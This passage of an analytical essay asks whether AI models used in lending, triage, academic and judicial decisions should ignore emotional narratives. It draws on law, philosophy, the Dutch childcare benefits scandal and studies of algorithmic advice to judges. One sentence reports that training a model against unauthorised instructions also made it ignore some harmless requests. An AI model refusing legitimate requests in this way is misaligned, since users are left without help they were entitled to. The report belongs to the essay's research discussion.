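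### Revising a medical judgement

Medical schools have a more direct test of how well people respond to new information. In a script concordance test, the candidate reads a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learns one more fact. The candidate rates how much this fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the value of the treatment, from −2 (much lower) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much higher). The score depends on how closely the ratings match an expert panel's, and an answer that only some experts chose earns partial credit.

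*Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy et al., 2025) tested ten language models on 750 such questions. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored about 68%. Models matched or outperformed medical students on several of the tests, but did not do as well as senior trainees or fully qualified doctors. They chose the extreme ratings too often and rarely chose 0.

The models tended to treat new facts as more important than the experts did, and often reacted when the experts thought no change was needed, which is nearly the opposite of rigidity. The test uses clinical facts rather than emotional accounts, and the models are now more than a year old. But together with the benchmark's results, it suggests that a model can apply explicit thresholds well and still misjudge how much weight evidence deserves. For example, a model may follow a rule to disregard a moving letter, but overreact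 to a minor detail when no rule applies.

### Too much invariance in image recognition

Researchers working on image recognition had already faced a similar problem. Much of their work concerns adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see the same thing but the classifier gives a different answer. An obvious remedy is to make the classifier ignore small changes.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that classifiers can also ignore too much. They used a neural network that can run backwards, turning its internal values back into an image. They combined the values that determined the answer for one image with the remaining values from another. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the classifier gave it exactly the same scores as the first, ignoring nearly everything a person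 would use to tell the two apart.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found that making a classifier less sensitive to small changes can make it more likely to miss changes that matter. They examined classifiers of handwritten digits designed to resist small changes. Some had a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size would alter the answer. The researchers made changes below that size that led people to see a different digit. The classifiers kept their original answers, as guaranteed, but those answers were now wrong.

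The reason is simple. Suppose that a classifier *f* gives the same answer to any two images whose distance is at most ε:

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*) whenever ‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ ε

If two images within that distance show different digits, the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them. The guarantee is safe only if no change of size ε or less alters the true answer.

Letters have no comparable measure of distance. A long account of a family's fear may not contain a single relevant fact, while the words "he didn't know who I was" may describe an emergency. A developer who trains a model to disregard emotional text can't simply set a limit on how much to disregard. Such training might make language models miss facts within emotional accounts, though this remains an open question. Wallace and colleagues' work gives some reason for concern, because training their model against unauthorised instructions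 also made it ignore some harmless requests.

The comparison has two limits, though neither affects the logical point. The image researchers looked for inputs that would expose a fault, whereas most hardship letters are not designed to defeat a model. The image classifiers also had no written rule specifying which features mattered.

### Whose account receives credit

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a related wrong, testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Ripley has killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. He treats her emotion as a reason to disregard what she knows. Fricker argues that this wrongs her as someone capable of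 knowing things, in addition to any practical harm it causes.

Disregarding every applicant's story is not this kind of injustice in Fricker's central sense, because it doesn't single anyone out. A model that applies the same criteria to everyone might even treat some patients more fairly than a nurse who discounts their accounts of pain because of who they are. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which Black patients at US veterans' hospitals received less urgent triage scores than white patients, and warns that bias can lead nurses to miss critical signs.

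Removing the narrative would remove prejudice only if the prejudice entered through the narrative. Somebody also has to decide which facts to measure and write down. If a nurse doubts a patient's pain and orders no tests, the structured file will contain no abnormal result, and the model will consistently make that patient wait.

Excluding narratives also affects people unequally, even when the same rule applies to everyone. The benchmark's academic rules, for example, don't accept a roommate's letter as proof of illness, but a student with the same illness who had seen a doctor might have had acceptable proof. People who can't afford a doctor, or who had to leave their papers behind, lose more when an institution disregards their accounts. The institution may still have good reasons to require documents, because anyone can invent an illness, but a model doesn't make that requirement fair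 by applying it regardless of the story.

Some people never get to give their account. When a scheme relies on families to request a review, relatives may not know they have this right or may lack the confidence to use it, as Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health* points out. The Melbourne hospital addressed this by having staff ask every caregiver, with translation where necessary.

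### Moving the evidence into structured fields

Supporters of stable models can reasonably reply that an institution can divide the work into two steps. First, a person or a model reads the account and enters any relevant facts in a form. Then a second system decides from the form alone. The mother's tearful remark becomes "new confusion since this morning, reported by mother", and her distress can't sway the second system because it never receives that part of the account.

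The Melbourne question reduces a caregiver's concern to a yes or a no, and staff ask follow-up questions to make sure the concern is about the child's condition. An articulate parent and one who can barely get a sentence out produce the same entry. Martha's Rule takes a similar approach to the daily question about how patients feel. NHS England's standards for the scheme, published in March 2026, require staff to ask the question the same way every time, with the same response options, then record the patient's or relative's own answer and act on it.

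But the second step can't use anything the first leaves out. The second system receives the completed form *s* instead of the narrative *n*, so two accounts that produce the same form will get the same decision, however much they differ. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality in information theory. Processing a message can't increase the information it carries about something else, and often reduces it.

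Sometimes a form has no place for a relevant fact because its designers didn't anticipate what a parent might notice. A yes-or-no question about whether a caregiver is worried also groups very different concerns under the same answer. One caregiver may be worried because a baby has stopped feeding, and another because an older sibling was once seriously ill.

At other times, nobody fills in the field. The hospital study *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns* looked at 12 patients whose condition had seriously worsened, six of whom needed high-dependency or intensive care, and found a relative's concern in only one patient's notes. The sample is tiny, and some relatives may not have been worried or may not have spoken up. Still, a model working from those notes would have had almost no access to what the families knew. In Melbourne,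 where asking was official policy, two-thirds of eligible visits had no recorded answer.

The first step also requires judgement, such as deciding whether "he's not himself" means confusion, or whether a period in hospital explains a missed payment. No threshold settles these questions, so emotional framing has more room to influence the answer. Gourabathina and colleagues found that models gave less accurate medical advice when patients used more emotional or anxious language, and a model that fills in forms might have the same weakness. If it enters "new confusion" after a desperate message but not after a calm one with the same content, the second system will produce two different decisions, and testing that system alone would not detect the problem.

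One partial solution is to add a field for concerns that fit nowhere else and have a person review any file that uses it. Martha's Rule works roughly this way alongside the early warning score, but the extra reviews take staff time. Of the 16,160 calls, 69% were not about acute deterioration, but 4,208 of those led staff to address other clinical concerns, such as delayed medication, and 4,107 helped resolve problems with communication or discharge plans. A lender or benefits agency would have to find out how many of its own extra reviews uncovered something the form had missed.

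## When the rules themselves call for compassion or discretion

Suppose a student misses an exam because her father is dying, and the university's rules let an officer make an exception for "compelling personal circumstances". The relevant facts are all in her file, and nobody disputes them. In the emergency room, a parent's alarm mattered because of what it might reveal about the child, but here the rules make the student's situation itself a reason for an exception. A model that dismisses her account as emotional misapplies the rules, even if its decisions are stable.

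### Rules, standards and discretion

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, fixes the outcome for anyone who meets stated conditions. A standard names a goal, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves a police officer or judge to work out what that required on a particular road in particular weather. In 1992, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow described the difference as one of timing, since lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge decides what a standard required after they have acted.

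Rules take less effort to apply than case-by-case judgment, and their outcomes are easier to predict, but they are crude. A minimum credit score of 680 excludes some people who would repay and admits some who won't. Many institutions therefore combine rules with discretion, the authority to depart from the usual outcome in a particular case. A lender might require a score of at least 680 "unless a manager finds exceptional circumstances".

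Combining a threshold with an exception complicates the idea of a rule-bound decision. The threshold settles the matter for most applicants, but the exception can decide the outcome for a few. The lender can't tell which applicants those are without reading what they have written about themselves.

### Equity and mercy

The idea that general rules need correcting in individual cases goes back at least to Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he asks how equity can be praiseworthy if it departs from the law and the law is just. He answers that laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement is correct. Lawmakers write what usually holds, knowing it will sometimes go wrong. When it does, a judge should supply "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". Aristotle compares this to the lead measuring strip that builders used on Lesbos, which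 bent to fit the stone.

Equity gives a judge limited freedom, because the judge has to ask what the law was for. Whoever set the 680 minimum wanted borrowers who would repay, and would probably not have made an exception even for someone living in danger. The exam date was meant to stop students from gaining an unfair advantage, so whoever set it would probably have excused a student at a parent's deathbed. Equity can therefore support a refusal as well as an exception.

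In *Equity and Mercy*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1993) asks why ancient writers linked equity with leniency, when a close look at a case could also show that the offender is worse than the charge suggests. She answers that people who do wrong have often faced obstacles that a bare description of the offence leaves out. The Roman philosopher Seneca went beyond equity to mercy, which allows a judge to find someone at fault and still choose a lighter punishment. Nussbaum compares the merciful judge to the reader of a novel, who follows a character's life from the inside without having to approve of what the character does.

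Tasioulas (2003), in *Mercy*, defines mercy as a form of charity that justifies punishing wrongdoers less than they deserve according to justice. He defends it against the objections that it is irrational, unjust and procedurally unfair. The objection about procedural unfairness bears most directly on stability. If a judge spares one offender and not another who did the same thing, the second seems to have a fair complaint.

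But mercy doesn't have to be arbitrary. If a violent childhood is a reason to reduce one person's sentence, it is also a reason to reduce the sentence of someone else with a similar childhood. Chun and Elkins treat everything outside the task-relevant facts, *x*, as a single narrative, *n*. For a decision that allows mercy, one would have to divide the narrative into the person's circumstances, *c*, and the manner of telling, *m*. A fair system could then satisfy

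*M*(*x*, *c*, *m*₀) = *M*(*x*, *c*, *m*₁)

while giving different answers for different circumstances. Two people with the same history would receive the same leniency, whether they described it well or badly. Stability of this kind is compatible with compassion. Stability towards the whole narrative is not, because it would also make the system ignore *c*.

### The case for impartial rules

In *Empathy and Its Discontents*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2017) accepts that empathy can lead people to help others but considers it a poor guide to what they should do. He defines empathy as feeling what you think someone else is feeling. He argues that it focuses on individuals, so it is insensitive to how many people are affected, and that it can motivate cruelty as well as kindness. In the Guernica interview *The Trouble with Empathy*, he adds that people care more about a little girl stuck in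 a well than about climate change, and devote more to someone familiar than to a stranger.

In his 2016 Carnegie Council talk, *Against Empathy*, Bloom describes an experiment that the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues published in 1995. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a dying eight-year-old, and could then move her up a waiting list for treatment to relieve her suffering, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About a third of those told to listen objectively moved her up, compared with about three-quarters of those told to imagine her feelings. Few applicants' letters come with an instruction to imagine how the writer feels, so a letter may well have a smaller effect. Still, in the experiment, moving Sheri up meant a longer wait for every child she overtook.

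Nussbaum, in *Compassion* (2001), traces this worry to the Stoics, who objected that compassion limits people's concern to what they can see or easily imagine. Adam Smith later gave the example of a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. He expresses sorrow and sleeps soundly, but would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day.

Nussbaum points out that one can insist on equal concern for everyone and still accept that misfortune matters. This view leaves room for compassion if it is evenly distributed, although the Stoics doubted that it could be. Bloom's argument also leaves room for compassion, which he recommends, because he objects only to empathy. Neither argument rules out a hardship clause. Before meeting anyone who is ill, lawmakers can decide that serious illness should count, so the clause need not favour whoever happens to be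 in front of them.

A more practical problem is that officials may use discretion badly. Suppose a strict rule gives the wrong result in 50 of 1,000 cases. Officials with discretion correct 40 of these but also make unjustified exceptions in some of the other 950. If they do so in more than 4.2% of those cases (40 ÷ 950), they make more mistakes than they would by following the rule. But this comparison treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a family loses its home because of a wrongful refusal, while an unjustified exception costs an agency a few hundred dollars, discretion may be worth having even when it produces more errors.

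### What a judge should do with emotion

Legal tradition has mostly favored impartiality. Thomas Hobbes wrote that a judge should be "divested of all fear, anger, hatred, love, and compassion". In *The Persistent Cultural Script of Judicial Dispassion*, Terry Maroney calls this expectation a cultural script and argues that it is wrong about human nature, because emotion does not invariably lead to bias or irrationality.

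Maroney (2020), in *Judicial Emotion as Vice or Virtue, Perspectives both Ancient and New*, draws on the view, held by many psychologists, that an emotion contains an appraisal, a judgement about what has happened and why it matters. Guilt, for example, involves the belief that one has done wrong. Such a judgement can be right or wrong, so an emotion can be too. Maroney proposes three tests for a judge's anger. The judge must have the facts right, the anger must concern something that matters to the case, and the values behind it must suit a judge in a democracy. One judge failed the first test by having a group of jurors jailed and strip-searched for ignoring an order to appear, when they had followed mistaken instructions to wait in the wrong courtroom. A judge who resents a lawyer for successfully appealing fails the third, because appealing is a legal right.

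Maroney developed these tests for anger, but they also work for sympathy. In the forged-visa experiment, sympathy for a father with a sick child was irrelevant to whether he had forged an identification card. It could be relevant at sentencing, where a judge may properly consider his motive. A judge who ignored it then would be as mistaken as one who let it affect the finding of forgery.

It is less clear what this means for a language model. Maroney cites evidence that people without a normal capacity for emotion become incapable of practical reasoning. This is a good reason not to demand emotionless judges, but it doesn't follow that a program needs emotion to give a child's illness the right weight in a decision. A model needs to respond, by whatever means, to the considerations that a person with justified sympathy would notice. It is harder to say whether it can do so when nobody has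 listed those considerations in advance.

### Sympathy in US death-penalty cases

US courts have had to decide fairly precisely which kinds of sympathy may count in capital sentencing, because the Supreme Court requires death sentences to be both consistent and tailored to the individual defendant. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Court rejected laws that gave juries unguided discretion. North Carolina responded by making death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder.

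The U.S. Supreme Court's *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) shows what this rule left out. James Woodson had been drinking heavily when another man, Luby Waxton, hit him and threatened to kill him to make him come along on a robbery. Woodson stayed in the car as a lookout. According to the prosecution, Waxton shot the cashier. A third man, who had gone into the store with Waxton, received a prison sentence after the prosecutor let him plead guilty to lesser charges. Woodson refused to plead guilty, maintaining that he was innocent because Waxton had coerced him. He was convicted, and the law required a death sentence.

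North Carolina's rule was stable, since no story could change the sentence once the jury had convicted. The Court struck it down in large part for that reason. The plurality objected that the law treated offenders as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". They also noted that automatic death sentences had never really eliminated discretion, because juries that thought the penalty too harsh had often refused to convict murderers.

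In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the Court considered a less rigid law, which let a judge consider only a few listed factors as reasons for mercy. Sandra Lockett had waited in the getaway car while an accomplice killed a pawnbroker during a robbery. The lead opinion held that the judge must be free to consider any aspect of a defendant's character or record, and any circumstance of the offence, that the defendant offers as a reason for a lesser sentence. A list of permitted factors may therefore leave out relevant ones, even if each factor on it is fair.

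In *California v. Brown* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a jury instruction about emotion. Albert Brown had raped and murdered a 15-year-old girl. At the sentencing stage, 13 witnesses testified for him, and he asked the jury for mercy. The trial judge told the jurors to weigh the evidence but not to let "mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy, passion, prejudice" or public opinion influence them. The Court allowed the instruction by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that jurors would understand "mere sympathy" to mean sympathy with no basis in the evidence. He added that, in such a case, emotion with no basis in the evidence was more likely to turn a jury against a defendant than to help him.

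Justice William Brennan, dissenting, replied that the instruction ruled out the response that evidence of a hard life is supposed to produce. California had argued that it excluded only "untethered" sympathy, but the wording did not make that distinction. Brennan also thought that jurors might take "mere" to apply only to "sentiment", because applying it to every item on the list would imply that some kinds of prejudice were acceptable.

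Justice Sandra Day O'Connor voted with the majority but shared some of this concern. She thought a sentence should be a "reasoned moral response" to the defendant's background, character and crime, not a product of mere sympathy or emotion. But she warned that jurors who hear such an instruction may wrongly conclude that they must ignore the defendant's background. Nussbaum criticises O'Connor for assuming that moral and emotional responses are entirely different. If compassion involves the thought that someone has suffered serious harm through no fault of their own, it can be part of the reasoning.

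O'Connor's warning also applies to instructions for language models. In their main prompt, Chun and Elkins could safely instruct the models to ignore the narrative because it contained nothing relevant to the decision. If a defendant's childhood is both harrowing and legally relevant, a similar instruction could lead a model to discard the mitigating evidence along with the appeal for pity.

*Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) allowed emotional evidence from the prosecution too. Pervis Payne had killed a mother and her two-year-old daughter and seriously wounded her three-year-old son. At sentencing, the boy's grandmother described how he cried for his mother and sister. The Court overruled two recent decisions and held that the Constitution does not automatically bar evidence about a victim's life or the effect of the death on the family. It still bars evidence so inflammatory that it makes the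 trial fundamentally unfair. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that victim impact evidence has no bearing on the defendant's guilt or moral culpability and encourages jurors to decide on the basis of emotion.

The decision illustrates another Stoic objection Nussbaum describes, that compassion has much in common with anger. Sympathy for the boy can easily become a desire to punish the man who hurt him. Sympathy also gives an advantage to victims whose relatives speak well. The majority answered that the evidence is meant to show each victim as an individual, not to compare victims' worth, but jurors may still be moved more by one family's grief than by another's.

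### Hardship in finance and at work

Most discretionary decisions have lower stakes and more definite criteria. Under US bankruptcy law, for example, most student loans survive bankruptcy unless repaying them would impose an "undue hardship" on the borrower and the borrower's dependants. In *Brunner*, an influential 1987 decision, a federal appeals court asked whether repaying would keep the borrower from maintaining a minimal standard of living, whether that hardship was likely to last, and whether the borrower had tried in good faith to repay.

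A hardship letter that is inadmissible in the benchmark's mortgage case could be central when the rules call for compassion or discretion. Even then, a sad story alone isn't enough. A borrower who writes movingly about a divorce but has a good income would probably fail, while one who lists rent, wages and a permanent illness in a dry table might succeed.

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for a qualified worker's known limitations, unless doing so would cause the employer undue hardship. Suppose a hospital requires all its nurses to work rotating night shifts, and a nurse whose seizures follow disturbed sleep asks for fixed days. If a system applied the shift rule to every nurse alike, the hospital could break the law. Federal regulations suggest an informal, interactive process in which the employer and worker discuss what the worker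 needs and what might help. A model that only reads a file and returns a verdict can't hold that discussion.

The nurse has a legal right to have her situation considered, so "compassion" may be the wrong word for what the employer owes her. This matters for stability because a manager who grants accommodations only to people he feels sorry for violates the same right as one who never grants them.

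### Would you want law students as judges?

GPT-4o decided the war-crimes appeal more like the law students than like the judges. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner suggested that this formalism might be a weakness, asking the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

Most people would say no. Students lack experience of clients, trials and the consequences of rulings, and that experience may help a judge recognize when a rule gives the wrong result. But the judges in the experiment did not clearly show this ability. They were more lenient towards a remorseful man on a question where remorse was, at least officially, irrelevant. A judge who knows when to depart from a rule may still do so for bad reasons. Posner and Saran leave open whether GPT-4o's closer adherence to the law made it a better or a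 worse judge, and conclude that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judging is.

Posner also said he wants a human to decide the closest cases "so we can argue about it". This argument is about accountability and would apply even if the model's decisions were as good as a human's.

Chun and Elkins name three settings in which stability under emotional framing may be undesirable: disability accommodations, asylum adjudication and end-of-life care. They warn that applying their findings in such settings could cause harm. The three differ in why a person's account matters:

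- In disability cases, the account explains what the person can and can't do, and the law requires an individual response.
- In asylum cases, it is mainly evidence of persecution. Compassion has a smaller formal role, although US rules allow asylum for some people who are no longer in danger if their past persecution was severe enough.
- In end-of-life care, what patients value and fear helps determine which treatment is right for them. A doctor who gave every patient with the same scan the same treatment would be consistent and often wrong.

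Chun and Elkins contrast these settings with loan underwriting and triage protocols, where they think rules should dominate. The division is useful but too coarse. Exceptions can appear in any field, so it is better to ask what each decision requires. A bank, for example, applies thresholds to new loans but may have a hardship policy for customers who fall behind.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

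A scandal in the Netherlands, which did not involve a language model, shows how much harm consistent strictness can do. The tax administration paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare, usually in advance, and later checked whether they had been entitled to it. A parliamentary committee published its report on the scandal, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020.

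The committee found that the administration had taken an all-or-nothing approach. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs often had to repay the whole allowance. For example, if a family's childcare cost €12,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and the parents could document only €11,000 of the total, they would have owed the full €10,000 rather than the roughly €833 required by a proportional reduction.

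The law had no hardship clause, so officials had no obvious way to allow for a small mistake or a family's inability to pay. Many parents also lost access to an affordable repayment plan because officials classified their errors as intentional or grossly negligent. Tens of thousands of families were affected, some of whom owed tens of thousands of euros. Parents described losing their homes, jobs and marriages.

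Warnings came years before the policy changed. In 2017, the National Ombudsman called the administration's treatment of 232 families disproportionately harsh. The administration had stopped their allowances during a fraud investigation. That year, a legal adviser inside the administration wrote that it had acted wrongly towards parents in that case and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

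The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had upheld the strict approach for years. In October 2019, it reversed its position and ruled that the administration could set the allowance in proportion to the costs parents had proved and could reduce the amount it recovered in individual cases. Parliament added a hardship clause to the general law on benefits in 2020. The government promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, then resigned in January 2021 over the committee's findings.

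The case is good evidence that consistency can make a bad rule worse. In the terms of *Noise*, the all-or-nothing approach had a large bias, and applying it more uniformly would have reduced variation without helping the families. An official who made an exception out of pity would have been less consistent but, by the standard the court later adopted, often closer to the right answer. The court's change of course also shows how hard it can be to identify "the rule". The text of the law left more room for discretion than officials and judges had assumed, so a model trained or instructed to follow the accepted interpretation would have repeated their mistake.

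The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is weaker evidence against impartial rules as such, because the tax administration was not impartial. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the administration had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including as an indicator in an automated system that selected applications for closer checks. More discretion for the same officials might have helped some families and exposed others to more prejudice. The case also can't show whether language models would have done better or worse than people. Human officials could have responded to the parents' distress, but for years the institution as a whole did not.

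### When stability is desirable

An institution has good reason to want stability under emotional framing when its criteria are settled and fair. Criteria are settled when people who understand the rules would agree on the outcome, as they would with the 680 threshold but not with "substantial progress." Fairness is harder to establish because testing the model can't reveal it. The Dutch recovery rule looked settled for years. A penalty that bears no relation to the size of the mistake is one warning sign of an unfair rule.

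The emotion must also be irrelevant to the decision, and whether it is depends on what the institution is deciding. A borrower's despair about a debt does not change a credit score, but it may lead to facts about income and illness that matter in bankruptcy. A patient's despair may matter directly to a doctor who is discussing whether to continue a painful treatment. An institution therefore can't label a type of document, such as a personal letter, as irrelevant to every decision.

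Strictness is easier to justify when there is a separate route for exceptions. In the earlier example, a strict rule gave the wrong result in 50 of 1,000 cases. Suppose officials with discretion over every case correct 40 of those but make unjustified exceptions in 10% of the other 950. They then make 105 mistakes (10 + 95). Now suppose they apply the rule strictly and consider exceptions only for people who ask, and that all 50 people with good grounds do so, along with 100 others. With the same error rates, officials would make only 20 mistakes (10 + 10).

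That result depends on people knowing they can ask. If only 25 of the 50 ask, officials correct 20 of their cases and the total rises to 40 mistakes, not far below the 50 under the strict rule alone. A refusal should therefore mention the exception and explain how to request it. If the model that drafts refusals also decides which files reach the exceptions officer, it must not discard the accounts that would show which files to send.

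Stability matters most where people differ greatly in their ability to tell a moving story. A student who writes fluently, has a confident parent or can pay a lawyer will usually make a better plea than one who is exhausted or writing in a second language. If pleas affect the result, the institution rewards those advantages. The same problem arises on the exceptions route, where the story is supposed to count. Structured questions, like the one the Melbourne hospital asked caregivers, can help there. An institution could ask every applicant who is ill how long the illness has lasted, what it prevents them from doing and who depends on them.

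## From a model's output to an institution's decision

The argument's fourth premise is that a model's stability carries over to the institution that uses it. Suppose the mortgage lender's model refuses every applicant with a score of 672, however moving their letters are. An emotional story can still influence the people who wrote the model's rules, anyone who summarised the file, the loan officer who accepts or overrides the model's draft, and anyone who hears an appeal.

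### Where emotion can enter

| Step | How emotion can enter | How an institution can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules and the prompt | Pity or anger over one case shapes a rule for everyone | Try the rule on a wide range of past cases first |
| Summarising the case | The writer leaves out or colours parts of the story | Let the applicant check the summary |
| Recommending a decision | The story sways the model | Test the model with matched narratives |
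| Accepting or overriding | The official reads the letter or meets the applicant | Require a written reason that the rules allow |
| Appealing | Confident people appeal more often and plead better | Tell everyone who is refused how to appeal |

Chun and Elkins's benchmark tests only the model's recommendation. Emotion that enters the decision earlier is easy to miss, because it looks like an ordinary rule or fact by the time the model runs. In 2013, Dutch media reported that Bulgarian gangs had defrauded the Dutch benefits system, and the outcry led politicians to demand tougher checks. That anger contributed to the strictness that later harmed many families in the childcare benefits scandal. A model applying the resulting rules could have passed any stability test.

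Summaries raise a similar problem. One caseworker may summarize an applicant's letter by writing that she "lost her husband in March and fell behind on her payments", while another may summarize the same letter by writing that she "blames missed payments on a bereavement". Asking the parties to confirm the summary, as the American Arbitration Association's system does, reduces this risk.

The effect of overrides is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recommends approval for a share *a* of applicants, whether or not their letters are emotional, so its own drift is zero. Officials overturn a refusal with probability *u*ₑ if the letter is emotional and *u*ₙ if it is neutral, and they never overturn an approval. The institution's drift is then

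Δ = (1 − *a*)(*u*ₑ − *u*ₙ)

If a perfectly stable model refuses two-thirds of applicants, and officials overturn 12% of those refusals after an emotional letter but only 3% after a neutral one, the institution's approval rate drifts by ⅔ × 9, or 6 percentage points. That is twice the margin that Chun and Elkins treat as practically zero.

The model may still have helped. If the same officials would have drifted by 15 points without it, its drafts removed more than half of that drift. Whether real drafts reduce drift in this way depends on how officials use them.

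### How officials use algorithmic advice

Critics of automated advice often worry about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer even when other evidence contradicts it. People may also show selective adherence, following advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in a Dutch study published in 2023. Participants made decisions about teachers after receiving a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

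In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. The second, with 904, gave the same result, but participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor this selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination.

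Sympathy could work the same way the stereotype did, though the experiments did not test this. A loan officer moved by a letter might accept a recommended approval without checking it further but search for reasons to overturn a refusal.

Courts used algorithmic advice long before they used language models. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a score for the risk that a person convicted of a nonviolent felony would reoffend. If the risk was low enough, the state's guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just on either side of the cut-off. Those who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The advice affected sentencing, but judges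 followed it in fewer than half of the cases where it recommended an alternative.

Young people reoffend more often, so they received higher risk scores, but judges tended to be lenient with them anyway. If judges had followed every recommendation, the probability of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. It rose by 4. Stevenson and Doleac connect this to a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for less blame, which the risk score could not reflect. This leniency looks more like legitimate mercy than a failure to resist a sad story. But in the courts where the tool had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

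Evidence from Kentucky suggests that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information. Judges there already knew whether a defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that such releases then rose by 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Some judges had probably ignored the risk levels until the law required judges to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off.

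Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame if the person released then commits a crime. Everyone can see that mistake, but jailing someone who could safely have been released goes unnoticed, because a person in jail has no chance to show that release would have been safe. McKay (2025) describes in *Who decides?* how a Kentucky defendant, Keith White, spent 83 days in jail before trial because he could not pay $7,500. The data fit Albright's explanation, although they do not measure what judges were afraid of.

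The same mechanism could make a lender's decisions more stable under emotional framing. A loan officer who approves an applicant against the model's advice is solely accountable for the loan, so advice to refuse may discourage approvals made out of pity. It may equally discourage an officer who has noticed an error in the credit record from approving the loan.

Even in Kentucky, the median judge overruled the recommended default about two-thirds of the time, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). In an earlier draft of the study, Albright estimated that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The uniform recommendation created this gap because judges could decide when to accept it.

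### Are overrides worth having?

An institution might respond by forbidding overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) gives that idea some support. It compares the results of each bail judge in a large US city with those the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court appearances or rearrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. These figures are estimates because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

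The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm and reduced racial disparities. They seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked. A ban on overrides would therefore remove some of the best decisions along with many bad ones.

The study also comes closest in this literature to testing emotional influence. Soon after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain unrelated, low-risk defendants. The stronger judges largely ignored the earlier case. Fear or anger may explain the difference, but Angelova and colleagues measured neither, and the disturbing details came from another defendant's case.

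Public pressure can enter at the same point. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. The algorithm did not change during this period. The paper also reports little change in misconduct, so the extra caution brought no clear benefit.

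Combining human and machine judgement is still difficult with language models. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors who could use the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors with access to the model often did not adopt its better answers. This matters more now that models are much stronger.

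### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The largest trial of a language model in a court system took place in Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. For each question, JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 Pakistani court opinions and statutes, adds the ten most relevant passages to the prompt, and cites them in its answer.

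The experiment randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it for judicial work. The second, of 180, received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control group, of 182, took only the general course and had no access to JudgeGPT. Judges with the specific training submitted about 212 more prompts each than judges in the control group, while those with JudgeGPT and the general course submitted about 25 more.

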